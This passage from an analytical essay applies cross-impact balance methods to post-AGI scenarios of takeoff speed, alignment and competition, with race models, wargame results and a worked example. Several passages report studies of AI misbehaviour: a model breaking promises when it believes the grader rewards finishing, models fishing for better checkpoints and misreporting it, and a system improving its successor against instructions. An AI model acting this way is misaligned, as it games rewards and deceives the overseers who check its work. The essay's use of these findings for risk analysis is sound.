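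Because the number of scenarios is finite, succession must eventually reach either a consistent scenario or a *cycle*, a sequence of inconsistent scenarios that repeats forever. Suppose accidents lead a government to tighten its rules on AI, strict rules prevent accidents, a period without accidents leads the government to relax the rules, and lax rules bring the accidents back. The two variables, accidents and rules, have two states each, which gives four scenarios. Succession runs through all four in turn, so none is consistent. An analyst who counts only consistent scenarios would miss this world, even though it could continue indefinitely without catastrophe if the accidents stayed small.

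### Four ways of running succession

Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for choosing what to change at each step:

- The *global* rule, which most users apply, moves every inconsistent variable to its highest-scoring state at once.
- The *incremental* rule also changes every inconsistent variable, but only to a neighbouring state.
- The *local* rule changes only the most inconsistent variable, on the idea that the strongest pressure acts first.
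- The *adiabatic* rule takes the variables in a fixed order, normally from the fastest to the slowest, and changes only the first inconsistent one.

All four rules have the same consistent scenarios, because each stops only when no inconsistency remains, but the basin weights can differ. Suppose Tom, Ray and Max agree while Nancy and Helen disagree. All five are then under pressure to take the opposite view. The global rule makes all of them switch sides, and after a few more changes the group reaches the scenario with a basin weight of 242. The incremental rule moves each of them one step, from agreement or disagreement to indifference, where they stay. Universal indifference therefore has a basin weight of 2 under the incremental rule instead of 1.

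Cycles can also depend on the rule. Two governments might each choose between racing to build AI and holding back, and each prefer to do what the other is doing. Their choices are consistent whenever they match. If one races and the other holds back, the global rule makes them swap places at every step. The adiabatic rule lets only the first government move, so it copies the second and the cycle disappears.

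The adiabatic rule has some appeal for worlds after AGI, because laboratories may change course in months while treaties take years. But the analyst must then decide which variables are fast, and that may depend on takeoff speed. Anyone who reports basin weights should say which rule produced them.

### Which scores matter

Weimer-Jehle proves four *invariance laws*, which describe changes to a matrix that leave its results untouched. An analyst may:

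- add the same number to every score in a judgement group;
- multiply all the scores that bear on one variable by the same positive number;
- multiply the whole matrix by a positive number;
- add a number to the scores one variable gives to a particular state, whatever the first variable's own state, and subtract the same number from the scores another variable gives to that state.

In each case, this is because the inequality compares the states of one variable with one another, and the change doesn't affect which state scores highest. The first law allows analysts to make every judgement group sum to zero. The third means that a cautious expert who never goes beyond 1 and a bold one who uses 3 in the same places will get the same consistent scenarios. If they fill in different rows of one matrix, however, the bold expert's variables will dominate only because that expert uses larger numbers.

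The second law needs a qualification that Weimer-Jehle does not make. Under the local rule, multiplying the scores that bear on one variable also multiplies its inconsistency, so it may change which variable moves first. In the starting scenario above, Nancy's inconsistency is 2 and Tom's is 1. Tripling all the scores that bear on Tom raises his inconsistency to 3, so he moves before her. The consistent scenarios stay the same, but the path changes, and the basin weights may change too.

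Other changes can alter the result a great deal. If Helen's influence on Tom is 2 instead of 3, it exactly cancels Max's when Helen disagrees and Max agrees. Tom can then hold any of the three opinions while the others stay as they are at the end of the path, and the number of consistent scenarios rises from two to four. Few experts could defend the difference between a 3 and a 2, so a count of consistent scenarios means little until someone has varied the scores. Some analysts also keep scenarios whose inconsistency is small enough to result from an error of judgement in the scoring.

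### What the scores cannot express

CIB gives no probabilities. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, group it with other methods that rate the strength of relationships on a scale. They consider such methods easy to use and well suited to exploration. But analysts cannot use the results to calculate an expected loss or as input to a probabilistic risk analysis.

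The method selects a state that leads by a single point, even if its rival is nearly as likely. If ten variables each have an independent 55 per cent chance of taking the state that the scores favour, the chance that all ten do so is about a quarter of one per cent. That combination would be the only consistent scenario and more probable than any other, but the actual outcome would almost certainly be a scenario the method had discarded.

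This matters most when the discarded scenarios include disasters, because a disaster that narrowly fails a consistency test may still be too likely to ignore. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2022) argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are problematic for risk assessment, where an estimate should err on the high side.

Roponen and Salo therefore return to probabilities, but ask for them in a different form. Experts first estimate the probability of each state, then how many times more likely one state, *a*, becomes if another, *b*, is known to occur. This multiplier, *P*(*a* | *b*)/*P*(*a*), is the same in both directions, which halves the number of multipliers to estimate. It also covers associations without direct causation. A heat alarm does not set off a smoke alarm, but if one is ringing, the other probably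 is too. CIB scores are meant for direct influence, so they are not interchangeable with these multipliers.

The estimates can still be incoherent. In an example about the electricity supply of an imaginary island, reasonable-looking multipliers produce joint probabilities that add up to 1.014. Roponen and Salo have a computer find a proper probability distribution that fits the estimates as closely as possible, instead of asking the experts to revise them. They used the method with the Finnish Defence Forces to study the effects of 3D printing.

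Many probability distributions may fit equally well, because eleven variables with three states each give 177,147 scenario probabilities but at most 495 multipliers to determine them. The distribution the computer returns depends partly on where its search begins. Roponen and Salo show how to search the other distributions for the highest probability that a chosen scenario could have. The same approach could put upper and lower limits on the combined probability of all non-catastrophic post-AGI scenarios. Those limits might be very wide, but even that would be worth knowing. They would also depend on estimates for individual states, such as the chance of a fast takeoff, about which specialists disagree.

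Roponen and Salo can also turn their results into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a table that gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Such a table can represent any joint effect, including those for which CIB needs auxiliary variables, and it allows for chance. The tables grow quickly, though, and a three-state variable that depends on four others with three states each needs 81 rows. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so modeling the mutual influence of rules and accidents would require separate variables for each period. CIB handles loops without difficulty, and much of the argument about post-AGI worlds concerns such loops.

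### Adding time

Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, treat succession as an analogy to a dynamic process in which inconsistencies act like forces. The steps have no duration, so they can't be read as years of history. The scores also stay fixed however long the process runs, and nothing disturbs the world from outside. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, which describes the method behind its Polycrisis Core Model, calls consistent scenarios possible stable futures, but they are stable only under these conditions.

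Kemp-Benedict and his colleagues relax the assumption that nothing disturbs the world. Their example has three trade regimes, three security stances and four levels of economic performance, which make 36 scenarios, four of them consistent. They then let lasting disturbances push each variable into any state that scores up to three points below its present one, and run succession again. Two scenarios with stagnation and nationalist trade turn into each other, since they differ only in whether countries' security stance is moderate or alert. Two scenarios with moderate growth and more open trade do the same. The four consistent scenarios are therefore better described as two stable worlds. A count of consistent post-AGI scenarios could exaggerate the variety of lasting worlds in the same way.

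Fixed scores are a harder problem. Before AGI, an analyst might score widespread paid work as promoting broad political power, because rulers need workers. Once machines do the work, that influence may weaken or vanish, so one matrix cannot describe both periods.

*How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019) introduces a dynamic version of CIB in which some variables have thresholds. The analyst solves a matrix for the first period, and if a consistent scenario reaches a threshold, the experts draw up a new matrix for the next period. Repeating this produces a tree of possible histories. Zhao objects in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) that the experts cannot know in advance which matrices they will need. He also mentions a version by Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues that treats succession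 as a chain of random steps. This version shows the routes to a consistent scenario but does not extend the analysis into later periods.

Zhao's own proposal is simpler. Experts write one matrix for each period at the outset, and the analyst solves them all and chains together the consistent scenarios with the largest basin weight in each period. But Zhao concedes that if the scores for good and bad states mirror each other, the best and worst scenarios have equal weights, and the chain may jump from one extreme to the other between periods. He suggests giving extra weight to better states when studying paths of development, and to worse ones when studying decline. This wouldn't help an analyst find out whether good worlds are rare, because the weighting would favour one answer from the start.

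A more basic cause of the jumps is that Zhao selects each period's scenario by its weight over all possible starting points, even though the world can start that period only from the scenario in which the previous one ended. Running succession from that scenario with the new period's matrix would connect each period's scenario to the one before it. If a world without catastrophe became catastrophic under the later matrix, the analyst could then see which variable changed first.

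## How takeoff speed, alignment and competition influence one another

Cross-impact balances needs a sign and a strength for every influence in the matrix. Takeoff speed, alignment and competition can influence one another in six directions. For most of these, there are respectable arguments for both a positive and a negative influence, so the best an analyst can do at present is give each score a range.

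In this section, takeoff is *fast* if it takes less than a year and *slow* otherwise. Alignment *works* if the most capable systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and *fails* otherwise. Competition is an *open race*, has *agreed limits*, or has a *single leader*. Each row of scores sums to zero, so −2 for "works" means +2 for "fails".

As in morphological analysis, only direct influence counts. If a fast takeoff intensifies a race and the race leads developers to neglect safety, the scores for competition already include this indirect effect.

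### From takeoff speed to alignment

The main argument for a negative score is that a fast takeoff leaves less time to find faults in a system. Researchers find them by testing the system, changing its training and testing again, and they would complete fewer rounds of this before the system became too powerful to correct. A slow takeoff would probably also bring small accidents first that people could learn from. Testing already has trouble keeping up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

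More training may create faults. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed would earn a reward.

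However, this finding is about the amount of training, not the speed of progress. A slow takeoff would reach the same amount of training later, giving people more time to notice the problem.

A positive score is defensible if AI systems can do alignment research, because a fast takeoff would then quickly supply many researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something close to this for the research group Epoch AI. They gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked for a new training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain after they adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups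 were misleading about this, so people had to check every result. A fast takeoff would not give those people more time for checking. However, Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, and a takeoff would by definition start from better systems than these.

A fair panel could score the influence of a fast takeoff on working alignment anywhere from −3 to +1.

### From alignment to takeoff speed

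The same experiment suggests why successful alignment might speed up a takeoff. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it had recognised what it was doing. If a laboratory's systems reported their results honestly, the laboratory could skip much of the checking and give them longer projects.

Firms' strategies can also tie the speed of AI progress to safety research. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that restrain themselves keep their AI exactly level with what safety research can handle, so faster safety research speeds up AI by the same amount.

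But alignment work could slow a takeoff, because it uses staff and computing power that could otherwise go into capabilities. An aligned system also stops when its developers tell it to, whereas a misaligned one might keep improving its successor against instructions. Failed alignment need not slow research much, because a dishonest system can still make progress where a computer can check its answers automatically. These considerations leave a range from −1 to +2 for the influence of working alignment on a fast takeoff.

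### From competition to alignment

A developer who takes time over safety may lose to one who does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game with *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

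Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

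*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 |
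|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, and so does a team that knows it is weak. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

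The model assumes, through the rule *c* − *s*, that precautions slow a team down, so it cannot be used as evidence that they do. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to its rivals or make an agreement with them.

Role-playing games allow both. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) ran 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* between 2020 and 2024, and draw lessons from them in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. The players typically form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, partly in secret, and a facilitator then works out the consequences. A dice roll usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the option to wait because of safety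 concerns, and no team ever waited. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, so ignorance of the danger is an unlikely explanation.

Still, this is evidence about an implicitly zero-sum game in which a bad dice roll harms no one. The lessons come from three facilitators who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

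Racing developers might nevertheless be careful if carelessness could ruin them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two companies in which a company that always develops unsafely loses everything with probability *p*. If each company must choose one policy for the whole race, unsafe development by both is the only equilibrium when *p* is below about 0.51. Between 0.51 and 0.92, safe development by both is also an equilibrium, and above 0.92 it is the only one. The risk has to be very large before it rules out carelessness, even though each company in the game bears its own risk in full, whereas much of the harm from a real AI disaster would fall on other people.

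Customers might also favour reliable systems, which would justify a positive score if customers could recognise them. The o3 experiment makes that doubtful, since a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it predicts that good behaviour will be rewarded. An open race therefore merits a score between −3 and 0 for its effect on working alignment, and agreed limits merit 0 to +2. A single leader has time to be careful but no one holds it accountable, so −1 to +2 is defensible.

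### From alignment to competition

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

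The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. Under pacing, a firm that gets too far above the threshold pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium.

Better alignment can favour either pacing or racing. Suppose the yearly risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, and that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year. Two equally advanced firms at the threshold are then both better off pacing than racing if the yearly risk exceeds (1 − *g*) × 10 per cent, which is 5 per cent when *g* = 0.5. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.8, both are better off pacing at any risk above 2 per cent. But if better alignment instead cuts the risk itself to 1 per cent, both firms would rather race.

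The sign thus depends on what "alignment works" means. Firms have a reason to hold back if it means that safety methods are improving quickly while the newest systems are still dangerous, but not if it means that those systems are already safe. Restraint also requires each firm to resist pulling ahead while the other waits, and Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can advance.

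An aligned system does what its owner promised it would do, including shutting down, which gives other states more reason to trust an agreement. But it also serves its owner's aims faithfully, which may be what a rival fears. In the games, strong safety efforts frequently failed because a state that was behind started a conflict to keep its adversary's values from becoming permanent. The facilitators came to regard a guarantee of each state's autonomy as critical.

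The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 shows how much countries and companies have agreed on while alignment remains unsolved. In the Dutch government's text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promise shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks enforcement power.

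Concern about unsafe AI can lead some rivals to negotiate, but it has not yet produced limits that bind the two leading powers. This weakly supports the view that people agree because they are worried, and it is little evidence of what they would do if the worry went away. Any score from −2 to +2 is defensible for the influence of working alignment on agreed limits.

### From takeoff speed to competition

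If AI improves slowly, a firm that is three months behind can catch up. In a fast takeoff, three months might separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, and the firm that is ahead when it starts may soon have no rivals. It is not obvious which firm that would be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, are the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

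In the games, however, several teams tended to reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, for example after someone published a breakthrough, and each then rolled separately for safety. In quite a few sessions, the runner-up attacked the front-runner before it could finish. A short lead may therefore result in a fight instead of a single leader.

A fast takeoff mostly makes agreed limits on AI harder to reach and sustain. In *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study bargains in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, because the country behind must still be able to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. A fast takeoff could move the gap through that range before the rivals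 finish negotiating. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. The faster AI improves, the more a cheating firm gains from the same period of secrecy.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to see how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other can use it to deter cheating.

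A fast takeoff might frighten governments into negotiating, but they may not reach an agreement that lasts. Races in the games often led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the players usually failed to find satisfactory terms. When they did reach a hasty agreement, some side often defected. A fast takeoff could reasonably score 0 to +3 for a single leader, −3 to 0 for agreed limits and −2 to +2 for an open race, provided that the three scores sum to zero.

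### From competition to takeoff speed

Competition pushes firms to spend more and wait less. The AI publication Transformer argues in *When AI starts writing itself* that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the loop. If people are the slowest part of the process, removing them is also how a fast takeoff would begin.

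Rivals can also slow one another down. In around a third of the more recent games, access to computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, where firms make the most advanced chips. Invasions and blockades set Western companies back, but they tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. Secrecy also slows progress, because competing laboratories repeat work that a joint project would do once. A single leader could pool everyone's chips and researchers and advance faster than any competitor in a race, or it could feel secure and take its time.

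Any score from −1 to +3 is defensible for the effect of an open race on a fast takeoff. Agreed limits that hold would slow progress more or less by design, so −3 to −1 is reasonable for their effect. The effect of a single leader could be anywhere from −2 to +2.

### Who supplies the scores

Analysts usually get scores from the literature or from a workshop where invited experts argue about one cell of the matrix at a time. Published work covers the six influences unevenly, with many models of how racing affects safety and hardly any of how alignment affects takeoff speed. An analyst who scores from papers may also copy a modeller's assumption into the matrix as if it were a result, which could easily happen with *c* − *s*.

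Experts do not need to meet in person. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends that AI developers borrow techniques from aviation, finance and nuclear power. It strongly recommends the Delphi technique, a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, and also encourages cross-impact analysis, which Kilian and colleagues have already applied to AI using a survey. Both techniques let experts take part anonymously, which makes it harder for one forceful person to decide the scores.

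None of these methods includes a rule for cases where experts disagree about the sign of an influence. If half a panel scores an influence at +2 and the other half at −2, the average is 0. In the matrix, that means no direct influence, which nobody on the panel believes. Solving one matrix for each camp is better because it shows whether the consistent scenarios differ.

### Panels played by a language model

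Language models have been a cheaper source of scores since 2026. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, with specialists in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to criticise each other and not to agree too quickly, but required them to settle on one answer for every item.

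The simulated panel chose 15 variables with three states each, which makes 14,348,907 possible scenarios and 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross simulated 10,000 histories in five-year steps instead of searching for every consistent scenario, drawing new scores at random around the panel's values. The standard deviation was 0.2 for the scores the panel was most confident in and 1.5 for those it was least confident in, and it grew for later years. If the draws follow a bell curve, a score of +1 with a standard deviation of 1.5 turns negative about a quarter of the time. Ross and Ross also added random shocks to both the matrix and the impact balances.

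The share of these histories with emissions in line with net zero grew towards 2050. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as industry, unions and consumers, then compared four histories and chose a path to net zero with little hydrogen, in which climate policy tightens only in 2045. We can learn little about the matrix from either the net-zero outcome or the late tightening. The stakeholders were instructed to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050, and the tightening in 2045 was a random step, since policy was one of the variables that could change by chance between periods.

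According to Ross and Ross, the method takes days instead of months, and more than 250,000 words of transcript record the reasons for each decision. Anyone can repeat it with a different panel. It would also suit the six influences above, because it accepts uncertain scores instead of forcing a choice between, say, −1 and +2.

A simulated panel cannot guarantee five independent opinions, because one model wrote them all. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopted extreme policies in simulated AI races, while people playing such games varied more. Scoring a matrix is a different task from playing a game, but a simulated panel's judgments could be similarly narrow, and its confidence ratings would not reveal this. On alignment, the model may also produce the scores the analyst seems to want, if its training has taught it to please its grader.

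Ross and Ross do not report any comparison with human experts. Such a comparison would be easy for takeoff speed, alignment and competition, because with the states used here the matrix has only 32 scores, which a human panel could probably fill in within a day.

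## A worked example with three variables

The example uses three variables: takeoff speed, alignment and competition. Each has two states, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios, few enough to check by hand with both methods. Takeoff is *slow* or *fast*, alignment *succeeds* or *fails*, and competition is either *coordination*, meaning agreed limits that hold, or an open *race*. The field is not exhaustive because it leaves out the single leader as a state of competition.

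The scores are illustrative. Where the previous section gave a defensible range, the score falls within it, but many other scores would too. Weimer-Jehle teaches CIB with similarly small matrices and warns readers not to take the results as solid statements about their subjects.

The *good world* is the scenario with a slow takeoff, successful alignment and coordination, and the *bad world* is the one with a fast takeoff, failed alignment and a race. These labels assume that people keep control of the future in the good world and lose it in the bad world. Neither method tests that assumption.

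### Excluding pairs

Suppose a panel rules out three pairs of states:

- a fast takeoff with successful alignment;
- a fast takeoff with coordination;
- a race with successful alignment.

Each exclusion deletes two of the eight scenarios. Two scenarios contain two excluded pairs each, so the panel deletes four scenarios in total. The four remaining scenarios are the good world, the bad world, and the two in which takeoff is slow and alignment fails.

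The first exclusion is redundant. Any scenario with a fast takeoff and successful alignment must also have either coordination or a race, and the other two exclusions already rule out both cases. Removing the first exclusion would therefore change nothing, while removing either of the others would bring back one scenario.

All three pairs are excluded on what Ritchey calls empirical grounds, so a panel that accepted only logical grounds would keep all eight scenarios. Even with the exclusions, we can infer little about how common non-catastrophic worlds are. Unreliable AI that improves slowly might or might not be containable, so the non-catastrophic share of the four remaining scenarios could be anywhere from one quarter to three quarters.

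### Scores and balances

CIB needs 24 scores for this field. Since the two scores in each row sum to zero, 12 numbers are enough. The table gives the score towards the first-named state of the influenced variable (slow, succeeds or coordination), and the score towards the other state is the negative of this.

| Influence | Score from the first state | Score from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff on alignment | slow: +1 | fast: −2 |
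| Takeoff on competition | slow: 0 | fast: −1 |
| Alignment on takeoff | succeeds: 0 | fails: 0 |
| Alignment on competition | succeeds: +1 | fails: −1 |
| Competition on takeoff | coordination: +2 | race: −2 |
| Competition on alignment | coordination: +1 | race: −2 |

A variable's balance is the sum of the scores that the other two variables contribute to it. In the good world, alignment receives +1 from the slow takeoff and +1 from coordination, so its balance is +2 and success is the favoured state. In the next table, a positive balance favours slow, succeeds or coordination, and a negative one favours fast, fails or race. A balance of zero favours neither state, so the variable may keep its current one.

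| Scenario | Excluded pairs | Takeoff balance | Alignment balance | Competition balance | Variables in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, succeeds, coordination | 0 | +2 | +2 | +1 | none |
| Slow, succeeds, race | 1 | −2 | −1 | +1 | all three |
| Slow, fails, coordination | 0 | +2 | +2 | −1 | alignment, competition |
| Slow, fails, race | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | takeoff |
| Fast, succeeds, coordination | 2 | +2 | −1 | 0 | takeoff, alignment |
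| Fast, succeeds, race | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | alignment |
| Fast, fails, coordination | 1 | +2 | −1 | −2 | takeoff, competition |
| Fast, fails, race | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 | none |

Only the good world and the bad world are consistent. They are opposites in every variable, which can result merely from how a panel fills in the matrix. Weimer-Jehle proves that if the scores are mirror images, so that swapping the states of both variables leaves every score the same, then the opposite of any consistent scenario is also consistent. Whatever a panel believes about AI, if it scores slow takeoff, success and coordination and then flips the signs for fast takeoff, failure and race, it will find that either both the good world and the bad world are consistent or neither is.

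The scores in this matrix are not symmetric, because a fast takeoff harms alignment more than a slow one helps it, and a race harms alignment more than coordination helps it. The pairing of consistent worlds is therefore not automatic here. But if a study reports that half its consistent worlds are good, readers should check whether its panel scored symmetrically. Weimer-Jehle's book treats such "bipolar" results as a recurrent difficulty in CIB practice.

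### A compatible world that does not last

The scenario with a slow takeoff, coordination and failed alignment contains no excluded pair, so it passes the morphological analysis. It is easy to picture the leading countries keeping to agreed limits while AI improves gradually and the most capable systems remain unreliable.

The combination of slow takeoff, coordination and failed alignment would not last, because its balances favour a change in two of the three variables. Slow takeoff and coordination each contribute +1 towards successful alignment, since researchers have time and nobody is rushing them. Failed alignment contributes −1 towards coordination, and slow takeoff contributes nothing to offset it.

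The outcome depends on which variable changes first. If alignment changes first, the result is the good world, where every variable is in its favoured state. If coordination breaks down first, the result is a slow takeoff with failed alignment and a race. That scenario is also compatible but unstable, because the race pushes takeoff from slow to fast, which leads to the bad world.

### Where the other six scenarios lead

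Under the global succession rule, which moves every inconsistent variable at once, all six inconsistent scenarios end in the bad world. The longest path starts from a fast takeoff with successful alignment and coordination:

| Step | Takeoff | Alignment | Competition | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | fast | succeeds | coordination | takeoff and alignment |
| 1 | slow | fails | coordination | alignment and competition |
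| 2 | slow | succeeds | race | all three |
| 3 | fast | fails | coordination | takeoff and competition |
| 4 | slow | fails | race | takeoff |
| 5 | fast | fails | race | nothing |

At step 1 the world is one change away from the good world, but alignment and competition change in the same step, so alignment recovers just as the race begins. The good world therefore has a basin weight of 1, meaning that no other world leads to it, and the bad world has a weight of 7. The two balances of zero are ties, and the weights are the same however an analyst breaks them.

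The local rule changes only the variable with the largest inconsistency. A variable's two states have opposite scores, so its inconsistency is twice the size of its balance. In the scenario at step 1, the inconsistency is 4 for alignment and 2 for competition, so alignment changes first, which leads to the good world. The starting scenario also leads to the good world, in a single step, because takeoff is its most inconsistent variable. The good world now has a weight of 3, including itself, and the bad world has a weight of 4.

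The remaining scenario has coordination, a fast takeoff and failed alignment, with takeoff and competition tied at 4. If takeoff slows first, alignment recovers next and the good world follows. If coordination breaks down first, the bad world follows immediately. Weimer-Jehle's wording of the local rule allows tied variables to change together, which leads to a slow takeoff with failed alignment and a race, and then to the bad world. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) changes one variable per step, so its version of the rule needs another rule to break the tie.

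With only two states per variable, the incremental and global rules are the same. Under the adiabatic rule, which changes variables in a fixed order of speed, competition's place in that order matters most. If competition comes last, all four scenarios with coordination lead to the good world and all four with a race lead to the bad one. An agreement that is slow to collapse gives takeoff and alignment time to shift to states that support it. If competition comes first or second, only two or three scenarios lead to the good world, depending on the order of the other two variables.

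So the same 12 numbers give the good world a basin weight anywhere from 1 to 4 out of 8.

### Changing one score

The score from successful alignment to coordination is +1, but the previous section gave equally good reasons for a negative score. Suppose the panel changes only this score, to −1.

The competition balance in the good world falls from +1 to −1, so coordination is no longer the favoured state. A run that starts from the good world first switches from coordination to a race. At the next step, under the global rule, takeoff becomes fast and alignment fails. The bad world is now the only consistent scenario, and all eight scenarios lead to it under both the global and local rules.

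The turning point is a score of 0, where the good world is still consistent only because of a tie. The good world is consistent at three of the five whole-number scores in the defensible range (−2 to +2).

A panel with this view of alignment should arguably also reconsider the effect of failure. If safe systems encourage racing, dangerous ones might frighten rivals into an agreement. Raising the score for failed alignment's effect on coordination from −1 to +1 weakens the bad world, whose competition balance rises from −2 to 0. But the bad world remains consistent because of the tie, and no other scenario becomes consistent.

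The good world in the original matrix is more fragile than the bad one. No two-point change to a single score removes the bad world, but either of two such changes removes the good world. Both weaken the support for coordination, which has the smallest balance in that world. This difference depends on the scores chosen for the example, but a real study can also look for the variable on which a good world has the smallest margin.

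A more thorough test is to draw every score at random around the panel's value, as Ross and Ross did for the German energy transition. Ross later compared such runs with other kinds of runs on the same data. Emissions ended high in 2.8 per cent of the runs with randomly drawn scores, and in a share at or near zero of the other sets. As he points out, the sets differ in several ways, so the random scores may not account for the whole difference.

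The three-variable example is small enough to do this without simulation. Let each of the 12 numbers vary independently around its original value with a standard deviation of 1. The competition balance in the good world is then a sum of two draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, and it is zero or higher 76 per cent of the time. The takeoff and alignment balances each have a mean of 2 and are high enough 92 per cent of the time. The good world is consistent only if all three are, which happens in

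0.76 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 65 per cent

of matrices. The same calculation gives about 85 per cent for the bad world. The two worlds have no scores in common, so the percentages can be combined:

| Which of the two worlds is consistent | Share of matrices |
|---|---|
| Both | 55% |
| Only the bad world | 30% |
| Only the good world | 10% |
| Neither | 5% |

These figures are shares of matrices, not probabilities of either world occurring. A panel that is typically off by one point would therefore miss the good world about a third of the time, even if the original scores were correct.

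### Adding a variable

Varying the scores cannot help if the matrix lacks a variable that matters. Ross acknowledges that omitted variables are outside his paper's scope, but suggests that analysts could include candidate variables in some runs and exclude them from others.

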